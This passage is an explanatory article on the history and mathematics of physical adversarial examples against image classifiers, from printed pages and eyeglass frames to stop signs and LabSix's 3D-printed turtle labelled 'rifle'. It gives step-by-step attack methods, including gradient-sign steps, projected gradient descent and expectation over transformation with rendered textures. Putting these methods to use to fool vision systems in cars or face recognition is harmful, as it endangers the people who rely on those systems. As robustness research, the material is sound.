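# The 3D-printed adversarial turtle and baseball and their influence on robustness research

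## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the first printed ones, 2013 to 2016

In October 2017 four students working as LabSix showed a 3D-printed turtle that an image-recognition program labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints. They had also printed a baseball, which the same program often labelled "espresso". People could easily recognise both objects, which differed from an ordinary printed turtle and baseball only in their surface colours. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). Researchers had known since 2013 that small changes to an image file could make such programs fail. It was much less clear whether the programs could also be made to fail on a solid object that a camera may view from any side, and the turtle showed that they could.

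### Classifiers and detectors

The program was Inception v3, a neural network from Google. It is a classifier, meaning that it gives one label to a whole image. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, set its input at 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 268,203 numbers. Its output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one per category. The network first computes a raw score z for every category and then converts the scores:

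p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_i)

Here x is the image, k is one category and the sum runs over all 1,000 categories. The label is the category with the highest probability. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the classifier has no output for "none of these" and distributes probability over the 1,000 categories for any photograph.

Those names come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and from the yearly competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people assigned each one a single category. A classifier's top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which its most probable category is correct. Its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among its five most probable. The copy of Inception v3 that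 Athalye and colleagues used had a top-1 accuracy of 78.0%, so it gets roughly one ordinary photograph in five wrong with no attacker involved. Any figure for an attack has to be compared with that error rate.

A detector has to find the objects in a scene, draw a box around each and label it. The detector in *You Only Look Once* (2015) divides the image into a grid. For each grid cell, it predicts several candidate boxes, a confidence score for each box and a set of class probabilities. It then multiplies confidence by class probability to score every box for every class. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, calls detectors the more challenging target because an attack must succeed in many boxes at different scales. An attack on a classifier has to change only one answer, and the object usually fills most of the frame already.

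### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer while people still recognise it. The alteration is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly and computed a barely visible perturbation for each. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper "ostrich". The team found such a perturbation for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

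Random damage does not have this effect. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed for the particular network, brought its accuracy to zero. (NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year, and traces attacks of this kind on spam filters back to 2004.)

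An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. For the turtle, this was "rifle". Targeted attacks are generally harder, and they also show more control, because a classifier with 1,000 categories can confuse two breeds of sled dog for many mundane reasons.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its gradients (explained below). In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Black-box attacks are plausible because adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their first experiments, but it was inconsistent. Among six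 digit classifiers, examples made for one caused errors on another at rates from 2% to 87%.

### Computing the perturbation

To train a neural network, a programmer computes how its error would change if each internal parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker uses the same method but holds the parameters fixed and computes how the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. These rates of change, one for each of the 268,203 input numbers, make up the gradient with respect to the input. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

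Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_true))

J is the loss that training minimizes, which is high when the true label has a low probability, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the image. The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by considering a unit that adds up its weighted inputs. If it has n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts its output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, so small changes to an image's many pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

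A gradient describes the network accurately only close to the image at which it was computed, so one large step is a crude use of it. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Step: move every pixel value a small distance α in the helpful direction.
3. Clip: if any value has drifted more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit, and likewise if it has left the range of valid colours.
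4. Repeat from the new image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that using gradients more cleverly would improve attacks little. For each of five small images, they ran the loop of gradient steps from 100,000 random starting points within the limit on pixel changes. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The evidence came from small images and particular networks, and they offered the general claim as a conjecture, but the loop became the usual tool.

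For a targeted attack on one image, the problem that the loop solves is this:

maximise log P(y_target | x′)
subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1

The formula selects, from all images x′ within a distance ε of the original x, the one to which the classifier assigns the highest probability of being the target class. The logarithm does not change which image is selected; it is used because training already uses log-probabilities. Researchers measure distance either as the largest change to any single value or as the ordinary straight-line length of the whole perturbation. The formula assumes that the classifier receives every value of x′ exactly as computed, so it does not account for the effects of printing, the camera lens, lighting or viewing angle.

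An attacker has even less direct control over the pixels when the target is a solid object. In computer graphics, a model of a turtle consists of a shape and a texture, which is the flat colour image wrapped round the shape. Rendering means computing the picture a camera would see of the textured shape in a given pose, under given light and from a given distance. If the turtle is turned over, the same texture gives a different picture, with the belly in view and the shell hidden. The attacker can choose the texture of a real object, but not the pose, light or distance in which it is photographed.

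### Printed pages

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to test adversarial examples through a camera, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They made adversarial examples for Inception v3 with white-box access, printed them on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, and photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. Each sheet had QR codes in its corners, which let software find the images in the photograph, straighten them and crop them to squares. They used ordinary indoor lighting and pointed the camera "approximately straight at the page".

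"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the one-step fast method, an untargeted step-and-clip loop, and the same loop aimed at the category the classifier had rated least likely. At the largest limit used for the printed images, ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, the loop ran for 20 steps. Each test used 102 images. The main measure was the destruction rate, calculated from the adversarial images that fooled the classifier as files. It was the share of those images that the classifier labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed.

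| Method (ε = 16) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered images | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Loop, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Loop, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

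Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class loop was almost perfect on image files, but its printed images lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 11 points compared with clean prints. The crude one-step method lost almost none of its effect when printed. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the loop's finer adjustments, which depend on exact pixel values that a printer and a camera do not preserve. The last column is consistent with that explanation. Both loops did worse there, even though the researchers had kept only images on which the attack had already worked with at least 80% confidence, which should have helped.

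They also tested simulated distortions on 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast undid few of the attacks, under 5% for the one-step method and the untargeted loop. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the attacks made with the loops. In a separate demonstration, they held printed images up to a phone app running a different model, and the app mislabelled a washing machine that it had recognised in the clean print. The attack had transferred to another model through a camera, but they ran no detailed experiments on this kind of transfer.

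All of these figures measure how often the classifier returned the correct label, not how often it returned the target class, so the experiment is evidence only for untargeted physical attacks. However, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that it understates the danger, because they did nothing to prepare the images for the camera. A much later repeat, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), supports this. It used six printed images and an iPhone, found that distortion from printing was the main obstacle, and in many cases reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero by computing the attack's loss from the model's predictions on physical images.

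### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues did design their attack to work through a camera. They targeted face recognition, again with white-box access. They had already found that a perturbation spread over a whole face needed to change each pixel by only 1.7 units on average, while printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9. So they stopped trying to make the perturbation invisible and put strong colours on the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the image.

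They then changed the objective to find a single colouring that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, rather than on just one. At every step they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on a nose. Extra terms in the objective penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras blur, and colours that their inkjet printer could not produce. A pair cost about 22 cents to print.

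Three of the researchers wore the glasses against two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. Untargeted attacks, which they call dodging, succeeded in 97 to 100% of photographs in five of the six trials. In the sixth, the original frames failed completely, but larger frames covering 10% of the image succeeded in 80% of photographs. Targeted attacks, or impersonation, were less consistent. Two of the six wearer-and-target pairs succeeded in every photograph, two in about 88%, and two in about 16%. With a confidence threshold that a careful operator might set, the success rates of the two pairs at 88% fell to 75% and 48%, and those of the two weakest pairs fell to zero. Three wearers is a small sample, but the trials showed that a printed object could steer a model to a chosen answer through a camera.

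It did so under easy conditions. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed pose only slightly. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a camera in the street would be a harder test. Conditions were even easier for the printed pages, because the software squared up every image before the classifier received it. Athalye and colleagues list rotation, skew, translation and zoom among the things that Kurakin's group did not evaluate. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that the prints seemed to work only from directly in front, with small variations in distance, angle and light.

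Both experiments also used flat patterns. Moving the camera slants or shrinks a flat pattern but leaves all of it in view unless the angle is extreme. Walking around a solid object hides one part of the surface and uncovers another, so an attack has to work with whichever part is visible. At the end of 2016, nobody had reported an object that a classifier would give a chosen wrong label from every side. By the summer of 2017, some researchers were arguing that ordinary changes in distance or angle were enough to eliminate the danger.

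## July 2017: whether a moving camera defeats adversarial examples

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, posted on 12 July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign argued that doctored road signs posed little threat to self-driving cars (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They pointed out that earlier physical tests had kept the camera close to the printed pattern, whereas a car photographs a stop sign from many distances as it approaches. If an adversarial pattern works only within a narrow range of distances, the car's detector will miss the sign in a few frames and find it in the rest, so a majority vote over recent frames would identify it correctly.

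Five days later, OpenAI published a picture of a cat that a classifier kept mislabeling as software zoomed in and out. That autumn, LabSix used the same method to make the turtle.

### An earlier argument from cropping

Luo, Boix and colleagues had already made a similar case for image files in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015). They proposed applying a classifier to only one region of an image, roughly as an eye fixates on part of a scene, and called this foveation. In most of their tests, they cropped the image around the object. Resizing the crop to the classifier's usual input size changes the object's scale and position.

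Luo and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers with the smallest perturbations they could find, which reduced top-5 accuracy to about 1% or less. When they cropped the same altered images to the object, using boxes that people had drawn, accuracy rose to between 78% and 83%, compared with 78% to 87% on clean, uncropped images.

Their explanation treats the classifier's score as roughly linear for small changes to the image. If r is the perturbation, T is the crop and w is the set of weights in the linear approximation, the score for the cropped adversarial image splits into two parts:

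f(T(x + r)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(r)

The first part comes from the object. Training photographs show objects at many sizes and positions, so the classifier has learned to give the object a high score even after cropping. The second part comes from the perturbation, which looks nothing like an object. The classifier has not learned to respond to it the same way at every scale, so the perturbation's contribution shrinks when cropping shifts and stretches it.

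Using the smallest possible perturbation favoured the defence, because a slight change to the image can undo an attack that barely succeeds. Luo and colleagues found that perturbations about five to eight times as large were enough to cause errors again after cropping. With perturbations of a fixed, barely visible size, the benefit of cropping was 30 to 40 percentage points, which is still substantial but well below the headline result.

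They also considered an attacker who expects the crop. Accuracy fell to 2–3% when they computed the perturbation on the cropped image, but recovered to 77–83% when they then shifted the crop slightly. They concluded that a defender could always switch to a different crop. But each of these attacks targeted a single framing of the object, and an attacker could also prepare for many framings at once.

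### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues extended the argument from image files to printed signs. They took 180 photographs of stop signs with an iPhone 7 from the passenger window while driving around, at various distances and angles and in varying light. They used the first 100 to attack Darkflow, an open-source version of the YOLO detector that already had a "stop sign" class. They used the last 30 to attack a sign classifier they had trained on German traffic signs. It had not recognised American stop signs, so they had added the other 150 photographs to its training data.

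Lu and colleagues computed three adversarial versions of each photograph, using the one-step fast gradient sign method, the step-and-clip loop with 20 steps, and L-BFGS. L-BFGS is the optimisation routine that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013, and it looks for a small perturbation that still produces the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues deliberately allowed strong perturbations. In the fast method, every colour value could change by 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, about three times the largest limit in the printed-page experiment. They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper, 520 in all, and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because A4 paper is much smaller than a road sign, these distances were meant to represent a few metres of road.

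Their main measure was the destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues had introduced for printed pages:

d = Σ C(xₖ) · [1 − C(x′ₖ)] · C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σ C(xₖ) · [1 − C(x′ₖ)]

Here xₖ is a clean image, x′ₖ is its adversarial version and T stands for printing and photographing it. C equals 1 if the model recognises the object correctly and 0 if it does not. The count includes only images that the model gets right when clean and wrong when altered. A value of 100% means that printing and photographing undid every attack.

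| Signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks computed on the detector (100 signs)** | | | | |
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast, one step | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Loop | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| **Attacks computed on the classifier (30 signs)** | | | | |
| Clean | 67% | 30% | – | – |
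| Fast, one step | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Loop | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The loop gives the clearest support for the claim about distance. At 0.5 m it cut detection from 65% to 29%, but at 1.5 m the detector found altered and clean signs about equally often. Lu and colleagues concluded that the fine pattern was no longer visible at that distance.

But the detector was poorly suited to this test. It found only 30% of the stop signs in the original full-size, unperturbed photographs, because many were small and far away. Cropping the photographs to the sign reduced this to 11%, apparently because the detector relied partly on the background. It did better on the printed signs at 0.5 m but found only 28% of the clean ones at 1.5 m, which left few detections for an attack to remove. The destruction rates are also consistent with counting only signs whose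 clean print the detector found at the same distance, in which case the 86% at 1.5 m comes from 24 signs out of 28. A majority vote over frames requires a detector that finds clean signs most of the time, and this one did not at 1.5 m.

Among the signs made with the classifier, those from the fast method became more effective with distance. They lowered detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the classifier attack's coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve from further away, and proposed that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. That fits their claim about a single pattern, but it also suggests that an attacker could choose the distance. The counts are very small, since 30% of 30 signs is nine. According to the table's caption, the signs made with the classifier were also tested on YOLO, so this half of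 the experiment measured transfer from a classifier to a detector, not how the classifier itself responded to the prints.

Lu and colleagues also tested the signs on the road. They cut clean and altered signs from large posters, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign, and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread an altered sign. It labelled one a sports ball in only two frames, which Lu and colleagues attributed to low resolution and ordinary detector error. It also detected the clean printed signs later than it would a real sign, because the prints were smaller and blurrier. In an indoor test with the camera about 20 cm from a poster, the detector mistook an altered sign for a toilet from one angle but recognised it from the others. This was their only experiment on angle, and they described it as simple.

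They also acknowledged a weakness in the attack itself. It pushed YOLO's entire output towards zero, including the box coordinates, so it used much of its limited perturbation on numbers unrelated to stop signs. An attack on the stop-sign score alone might have survived better, but they left that for later work.

The experiment tested existing attacks, each computed for one image at one size, but the paper's title made a much broader claim. The text was more careful, and near the end Lu and colleagues asked, "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" They expected such examples, if anyone could make them, to reveal a lot about how neural networks represent patterns. If no one could, adversarial examples might be a curiosity of little practical importance.

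### The replies

The news site Quartz asked other researchers about the paper. Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, interpreted the same figures differently, saying that "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the stop-sign detector. The drop from 65% to 29% at 0.5 m supports this. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed, and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably design a pattern to work at different angles. A year earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly predicted that physical attacks would succeed more often once attackers modelled the printing and photographing in the computation.

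David Forsyth, the professor on the Illinois team, gave Quartz a more modest account than the paper's title. He said the team had examined a small question, whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed.'"

Hardly anyone disputed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, but people disagreed about how much that matters for security. A defence that relies on attackers not having thought of camera movement works only until someone thinks of it, which in this case took less than a week.

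### The cat and the average over views

*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), posted on OpenAI's website on 17 July, began by confirming the fragility. Anish Athalye, later the first author of the turtle paper, had computed an ordinary adversarial example from a photograph of a tabby cat, and Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". On an image 299 pixels wide, that zoom shifts every point by less than a pixel. But the software recomputes each pixel as a blend of its neighbours, and the perturbation probably depended on the exact pixel values.

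Athalye then changed what the attack was trying to achieve. Instead of looking for a picture that fools the classifier as it stands, the program looked for one that fools it after a random zoom. A week later Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, also of OpenAI, set out the method in a three-page paper, the first version of the one that Athalye and colleagues presented at ICML in 2018. They named the method expectation over transformation, or EOT. An expectation is an average weighted by probability. The problem that EOT solves is:

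maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ]
subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker chooses T, a distribution of transformations such as all zooms between 1x and 5x with equal probability, and t is one transformation drawn from it. The subscript ∞ means the limit ε applies to the largest change in any single colour value. The attack differs from the ordinary targeted attack only in that the classifier receives t(x′) instead of x′, and the attacker maximises an average over all possible t. The attacker still makes only one altered picture, x′, which has to work at every zoom.

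The logarithm matters more here than in the ordinary attack. A view that gives the target class a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average, while one that gives it 0.001 contributes about −6.9. The attacker therefore gains most by raising the target's probability in views where the attack fails. Even so, a high average does not guarantee success in any particular view.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are infinitely many zooms between 1x and 5x. Gradient descent only needs its gradient, though, and a small random sample is enough to estimate that. To see why, suppose that T contained just m transformations with probabilities p₁ to pₘ. The average would be an ordinary sum:

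p₁ · log P(y_target | t₁(x′)) + … + pₘ · log P(y_target | tₘ(x′))

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker has fixed the probabilities beforehand, so they do not change when x′ changes. It follows that the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ] = E_{t∼T} [ ∇ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ]

With a continuous range of zooms, an integral takes the place of the sum, and the equation still holds under mild conditions on smoothness. The right-hand side is an average like any other, so the attacker can estimate it as a pollster estimates an average, from a random sample. For n randomly drawn transformations the estimate is:

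(1/n) · Σ ∇ log P(y_target | tᵢ(x′))

The estimate is noisy, and quadrupling n only halves its typical error. But it is right on average, and the program draws new transformations at every step, so the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. Programmers train neural networks in the same way, using a small random batch of photographs to estimate the gradient over a huge collection.

One step of the attack then runs as follows:

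1. Draw n random transformations from T.
2. Apply each of them to the current picture and pass the results through the classifier.
3. Compute the gradient of each log-probability with respect to the picture before the transformation, and average the n gradients.
4. Step along the average and clip, as in the ordinary loop.

Step 3 works only if the program can trace how a change to an original pixel alters the transformed picture. For zooms and rotations this is easy, since each new pixel is a weighted blend of old ones. A real printer or camera offers no such formula, so the attacker has to use simulated distortions and hope that they cover the real ones. (For a solid object, t has to include the rendering.)

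*A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye's worked example with code, shows how little the method adds to an ordinary attack. Athalye first alters a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labels it "guacamole", in 100 steps and with no colour value changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. This attack fails when the picture is rotated by 22.5 degrees. The robust version averages over 10 random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way at each step, and it keeps the label "guacamole" with high confidence at 22.5 degrees. To achieve this, Athalye allowed changes of up to 8 instead of 2 and ran 300 steps, which required 3,000 gradients instead of 100.

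Attackers still use this form of the method. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on altered traffic signs, averages gradients over random rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes in scale, brightness and contrast.

### Zooms from 1x to 5x

The short July 2017 paper compared three ways of making a single picture that stays adversarial at every zoom from 1x to 5x. Athalye and Sutskever again used Inception v3 and a photograph of a tabby cat, with "oil filter" as the target class. They set ε at 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 out of 255, and changed only the pixels in a box around the cat.

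A picture optimised with plain projected gradient descent at 1x zoom worked only at that zoom. A picture optimised for five fixed zooms together (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x) worked at those five but failed at zooms in between. EOT, with zooms drawn at random from the whole range, produced a picture that worked throughout the range.

The failure with five fixed zooms suggests that preparing for several views is not enough if the attacker always uses the same ones. The program finds a pattern that suits only those five resized pictures. Random draws prevent this because the program almost never gets the same zoom twice, so it can only improve the average with a pattern that also works on zooms it has not tried. Sharif and colleagues had already optimised their glasses over a set of photographs with small random shifts and rotations. EOT generalised this precaution, letting the attacker choose any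 range of distortions that a program can simulate.

The result also undercut Luo and colleagues' argument that a defender can always pick a crop for which the attacker did not prepare. If the attacker prepares for a whole range of positions and scales, the defender has to find a crop outside that range that still shows the object clearly. Athalye and Sutskever cited both Luo's group and the Illinois paper as work that had treated such transformations as protection. They did not run either group's experiment with the new attack, so the cat is a counterexample to the general argument but does not show how well EOT would have worked against those particular systems.

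In a further test, they widened T to include rotation, translation, random noise and brightness changes as well as zoom. The classifier gave the label "oil filter" to every randomly transformed copy they show. Athalye's post had described a similar cat image a week earlier.

They also printed their adversarial pictures and pointed an ordinary phone camera at them from different distances and angles. A video shows the wrong label persisting as the camera moves. In the version Quartz described, the software labeled a printed kitten a "monitor" or a "desktop computer". Athalye and Sutskever report that the pictures stayed adversarial but don't give a frame count or a success rate. Their target was also easier, because they attacked a classifier labeling a flat picture, while Lu and colleagues in Illinois had used a detector that had to find a sign in a scene.

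In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) revisited the exchange in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They accepted that most people would probably not notice the slight blurring of the fur in the cat image made to withstand zoom alone. But they objected that the image made to withstand both zoom and rotation had visible artifacts, and that few people would take it for an untouched photograph.

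## Autumn 2017: how the colours of the turtle and baseball were computed and printed

Athalye's robust cat was a flat picture, so zooming or rotating it showed the same pixels at a different size or angle. For a solid object, the program also has to compute which part of the surface a camera would see from each side, and how changing the object's colours would change that view. Athalye and three other students had solved this by the end of October 2017.

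### Authors and publication history

The four students were Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, all members of LabSix. Athalye, Engstrom and Ilyas were also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and shared equal credit for the paper. Ilya Sutskever, Athalye's co-author in July, did not co-write this paper, but the students thanked him for feedback on early parts of the work.

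The researchers posted the paper on 30 October 2017, marked as under review for ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. They announced it a day later in LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), writing that Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". Their paper reported lower rates, 82% of photographs for the turtle and 59% for the baseball. The press coverage that LabSix lists includes a BBC story and a Guardian story headlined "Shotgun shell: Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle".

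Athalye and colleagues also gave a talk with a demonstration at a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NIPS 2017. In their short paper for the workshop, they put more weight on what the result meant for defences, arguing that noise, scaling, rotation and shifting do not protect a classifier against an attacker who has prepared for them.

ICLR did not accept the paper, which is not among the 337 accepted papers listed in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*. The reviewers may have rejected it, or the students may have withdrawn it. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 statistics* lists 496 rejections and 60 withdrawals out of 1,013 submissions. ICML accepted the paper a few months later, and Athalye and colleagues presented it there as a talk in July 2018.

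The two printed objects and their success rates stayed the same from October to July, but Athalye and colleagues doubled the number of simulated objects from 100 to 200 and toned down their claims. In October, they wrote that they "definitively show that adversarial examples pose a real threat in the physical world". In the ICML abstract, they say only that the results demonstrate that adversarial objects exist in the physical world.

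### A picture as a weighted sum of texture points

The students kept the shape fixed and let the program change only the texture. In the EOT formula, x is now the original texture and x′ the altered one. Each transformation t turns a texture into a picture of the object in one pose.

To improve the texture, the program must calculate how a small change to any point on it would alter the picture. Ordinary renderers draw pictures but don't compute these rates of change, or gradients. The relation between pose and picture is also complicated, because turning the turtle by one degree can hide part of a flipper behind the shell.

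But the program never has to compute how the picture changes with the pose. It draws a pose at random and holds it fixed while it computes the gradient, so only the dependence on the texture matters, and that is simple. In a fixed pose, each pixel shows a particular place on the surface, and that place corresponds to a particular spot in the texture. The spot usually falls between texture points, so the renderer blends the nearest ones in fixed proportions. Each pixel is therefore a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant:

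pixel i = M_i1 · x_1 + M_i2 · x_2 + … + M_in · x_n + b_i

For the whole picture, this becomes:

t(x) = Mx + b

M is a table of weights (a matrix) with one row for each pixel and one column for each texture point. A pixel that shows the background has only zeros in its row, and its colour comes from b. A texture point on the far side of the object has only zeros in its column, so changing the point's colour does not affect this view. When the object turns, the renderer produces a different M and b.

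M would be enormous if the program stored every entry. For a texture of 1,000 by 1,000 points and one colour channel, M has 89,401 rows, one for each pixel of Inception v3's input, and a million columns, or about 89 billion entries. But if each pixel blends four neighbouring texture points, at most 357,604 of those entries differ from zero. Software for sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, stores and multiplies only the non-zero entries.

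A standard renderer works out which texture points belong to which pixel when it draws a picture. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to return this map for each view, in the form of M and b. Their own program then computed Mx + b and differentiated it, so they did not have to differentiate through the rest of the renderer.

The same weights carry the gradient back from the picture to the texture. A backward pass through Inception v3 gives the gradient of the target class's log-probability for every pixel. A texture point affects the result through every pixel in which it appears, so its own gradient is a weighted sum over those pixels:

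gradient for texture point j = Σ_i M_ij · (gradient for pixel i)

In matrix notation this is Mᵀg, where g is the list of pixel gradients and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.

Another team, working on road signs at the same time, optimised over photographs taken by hand instead of rendered images. Athalye and colleagues objected that this approach needs many photographs for every new object, and that for a solid object there is no trivial way to tell how a change in the texture would show up in a photograph. With a renderer, the attacker can compute this for any number of poses, although the views are only simulated.

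### Two poses worked through

A tiny example shows how the program combines views that call for different changes. Take a texture with only three points, in shades of grey from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a camera with only two pixels. The object fills the whole view, so b is zero. The texture is:

x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8)

In pose A, each pixel blends two neighbouring texture points equally. The rows of M are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the picture is (0.35, 0.65). In pose B, the object has turned so that texture point 1 is out of sight. The rows are now (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the picture is (0.5, 0.8).

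Suppose the backward pass gives pixel gradients of (0.4, −0.2) in pose A and (0.6, 0.2) in pose B. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second would make the target class more probable in pose A, while brightening both would make it more probable in pose B.

The program maps each pair of gradients back to the texture. For pose A the calculation is:

- Point 1 appears only in the first pixel, with weight 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
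- Point 2 appears in both pixels, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1.
- Point 3 appears only in the second pixel, which gives 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1.

For pose B, point 1 gets 0 because the camera cannot see it, and points 2 and 3 get the pixel gradients unchanged. The program then averages the two poses:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texture | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
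| Gradient from pose A | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient from pose B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average gradient | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Texture after a step of 0.1 × the average | 0.21 | 0.535 | 0.805 |

Brightening point 2 helps in both poses, so this point changes most. Brightening point 3 helps in pose B but hurts in pose A, so the effects mostly cancel and the point changes very little. Point 1 matters only in pose A, so averaging halves its gradient without cancelling it.

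To a first approximation, this step raises the log-probability of the target class by 0.005 in pose A and 0.022 in pose B. Pose A gains even though the program moved point 3 in the wrong direction for it, because the changes to points 1 and 2 outweigh that loss. A real texture has far more points and the program samples many more poses, but it resolves conflicts the same way. A colour change that helps in a few views and hurts in many tends to cancel out in the average, so the program has to find changes that help in most of the views where they are visible.

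Neighbouring poses of a solid object share most of their visible surface, so much the same pattern has to work for both. Opposite poses share almost no visible surface, so the program can put one pattern on the turtle's belly and another on its shell, as long as each leads to the same label. This makes the problem easier than it seems, although the two patterns must also work together in side views, which show some of both.

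### The penalty on visible change

If the program could change the texture without limit, it could simply paint a rifle on the shell. In July, Athalye and Sutskever had limited the change to any single colour value of the altered picture. For a solid object, Athalye and colleagues limited the average change in what the camera receives:

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) ]
subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

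Here d measures the distance between two pictures. The same t is applied to the original and the altered texture, so they are always compared in the same pose, under the same light and against the same background, and turning the object does not count as a change.

The distance applies to the rendered view because that is what the classifier and a human onlooker receive. The texture file is a poor guide to how different the object looks, since some parts of it may cover a large area of the shell and others a small fold, and some may rarely face the camera. In the two-pose example, brightening point 1 by 0.1 changes one pixel of pose A by 0.05 and none of pose B. Brightening point 2 by 0.1 changes both pixels of pose A by 0.05 and one pixel of pose B by 0.1. The two edits are the same size in the texture file, but the sum of squared pixel differences, averaged over the poses, is six times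 as large for the second.

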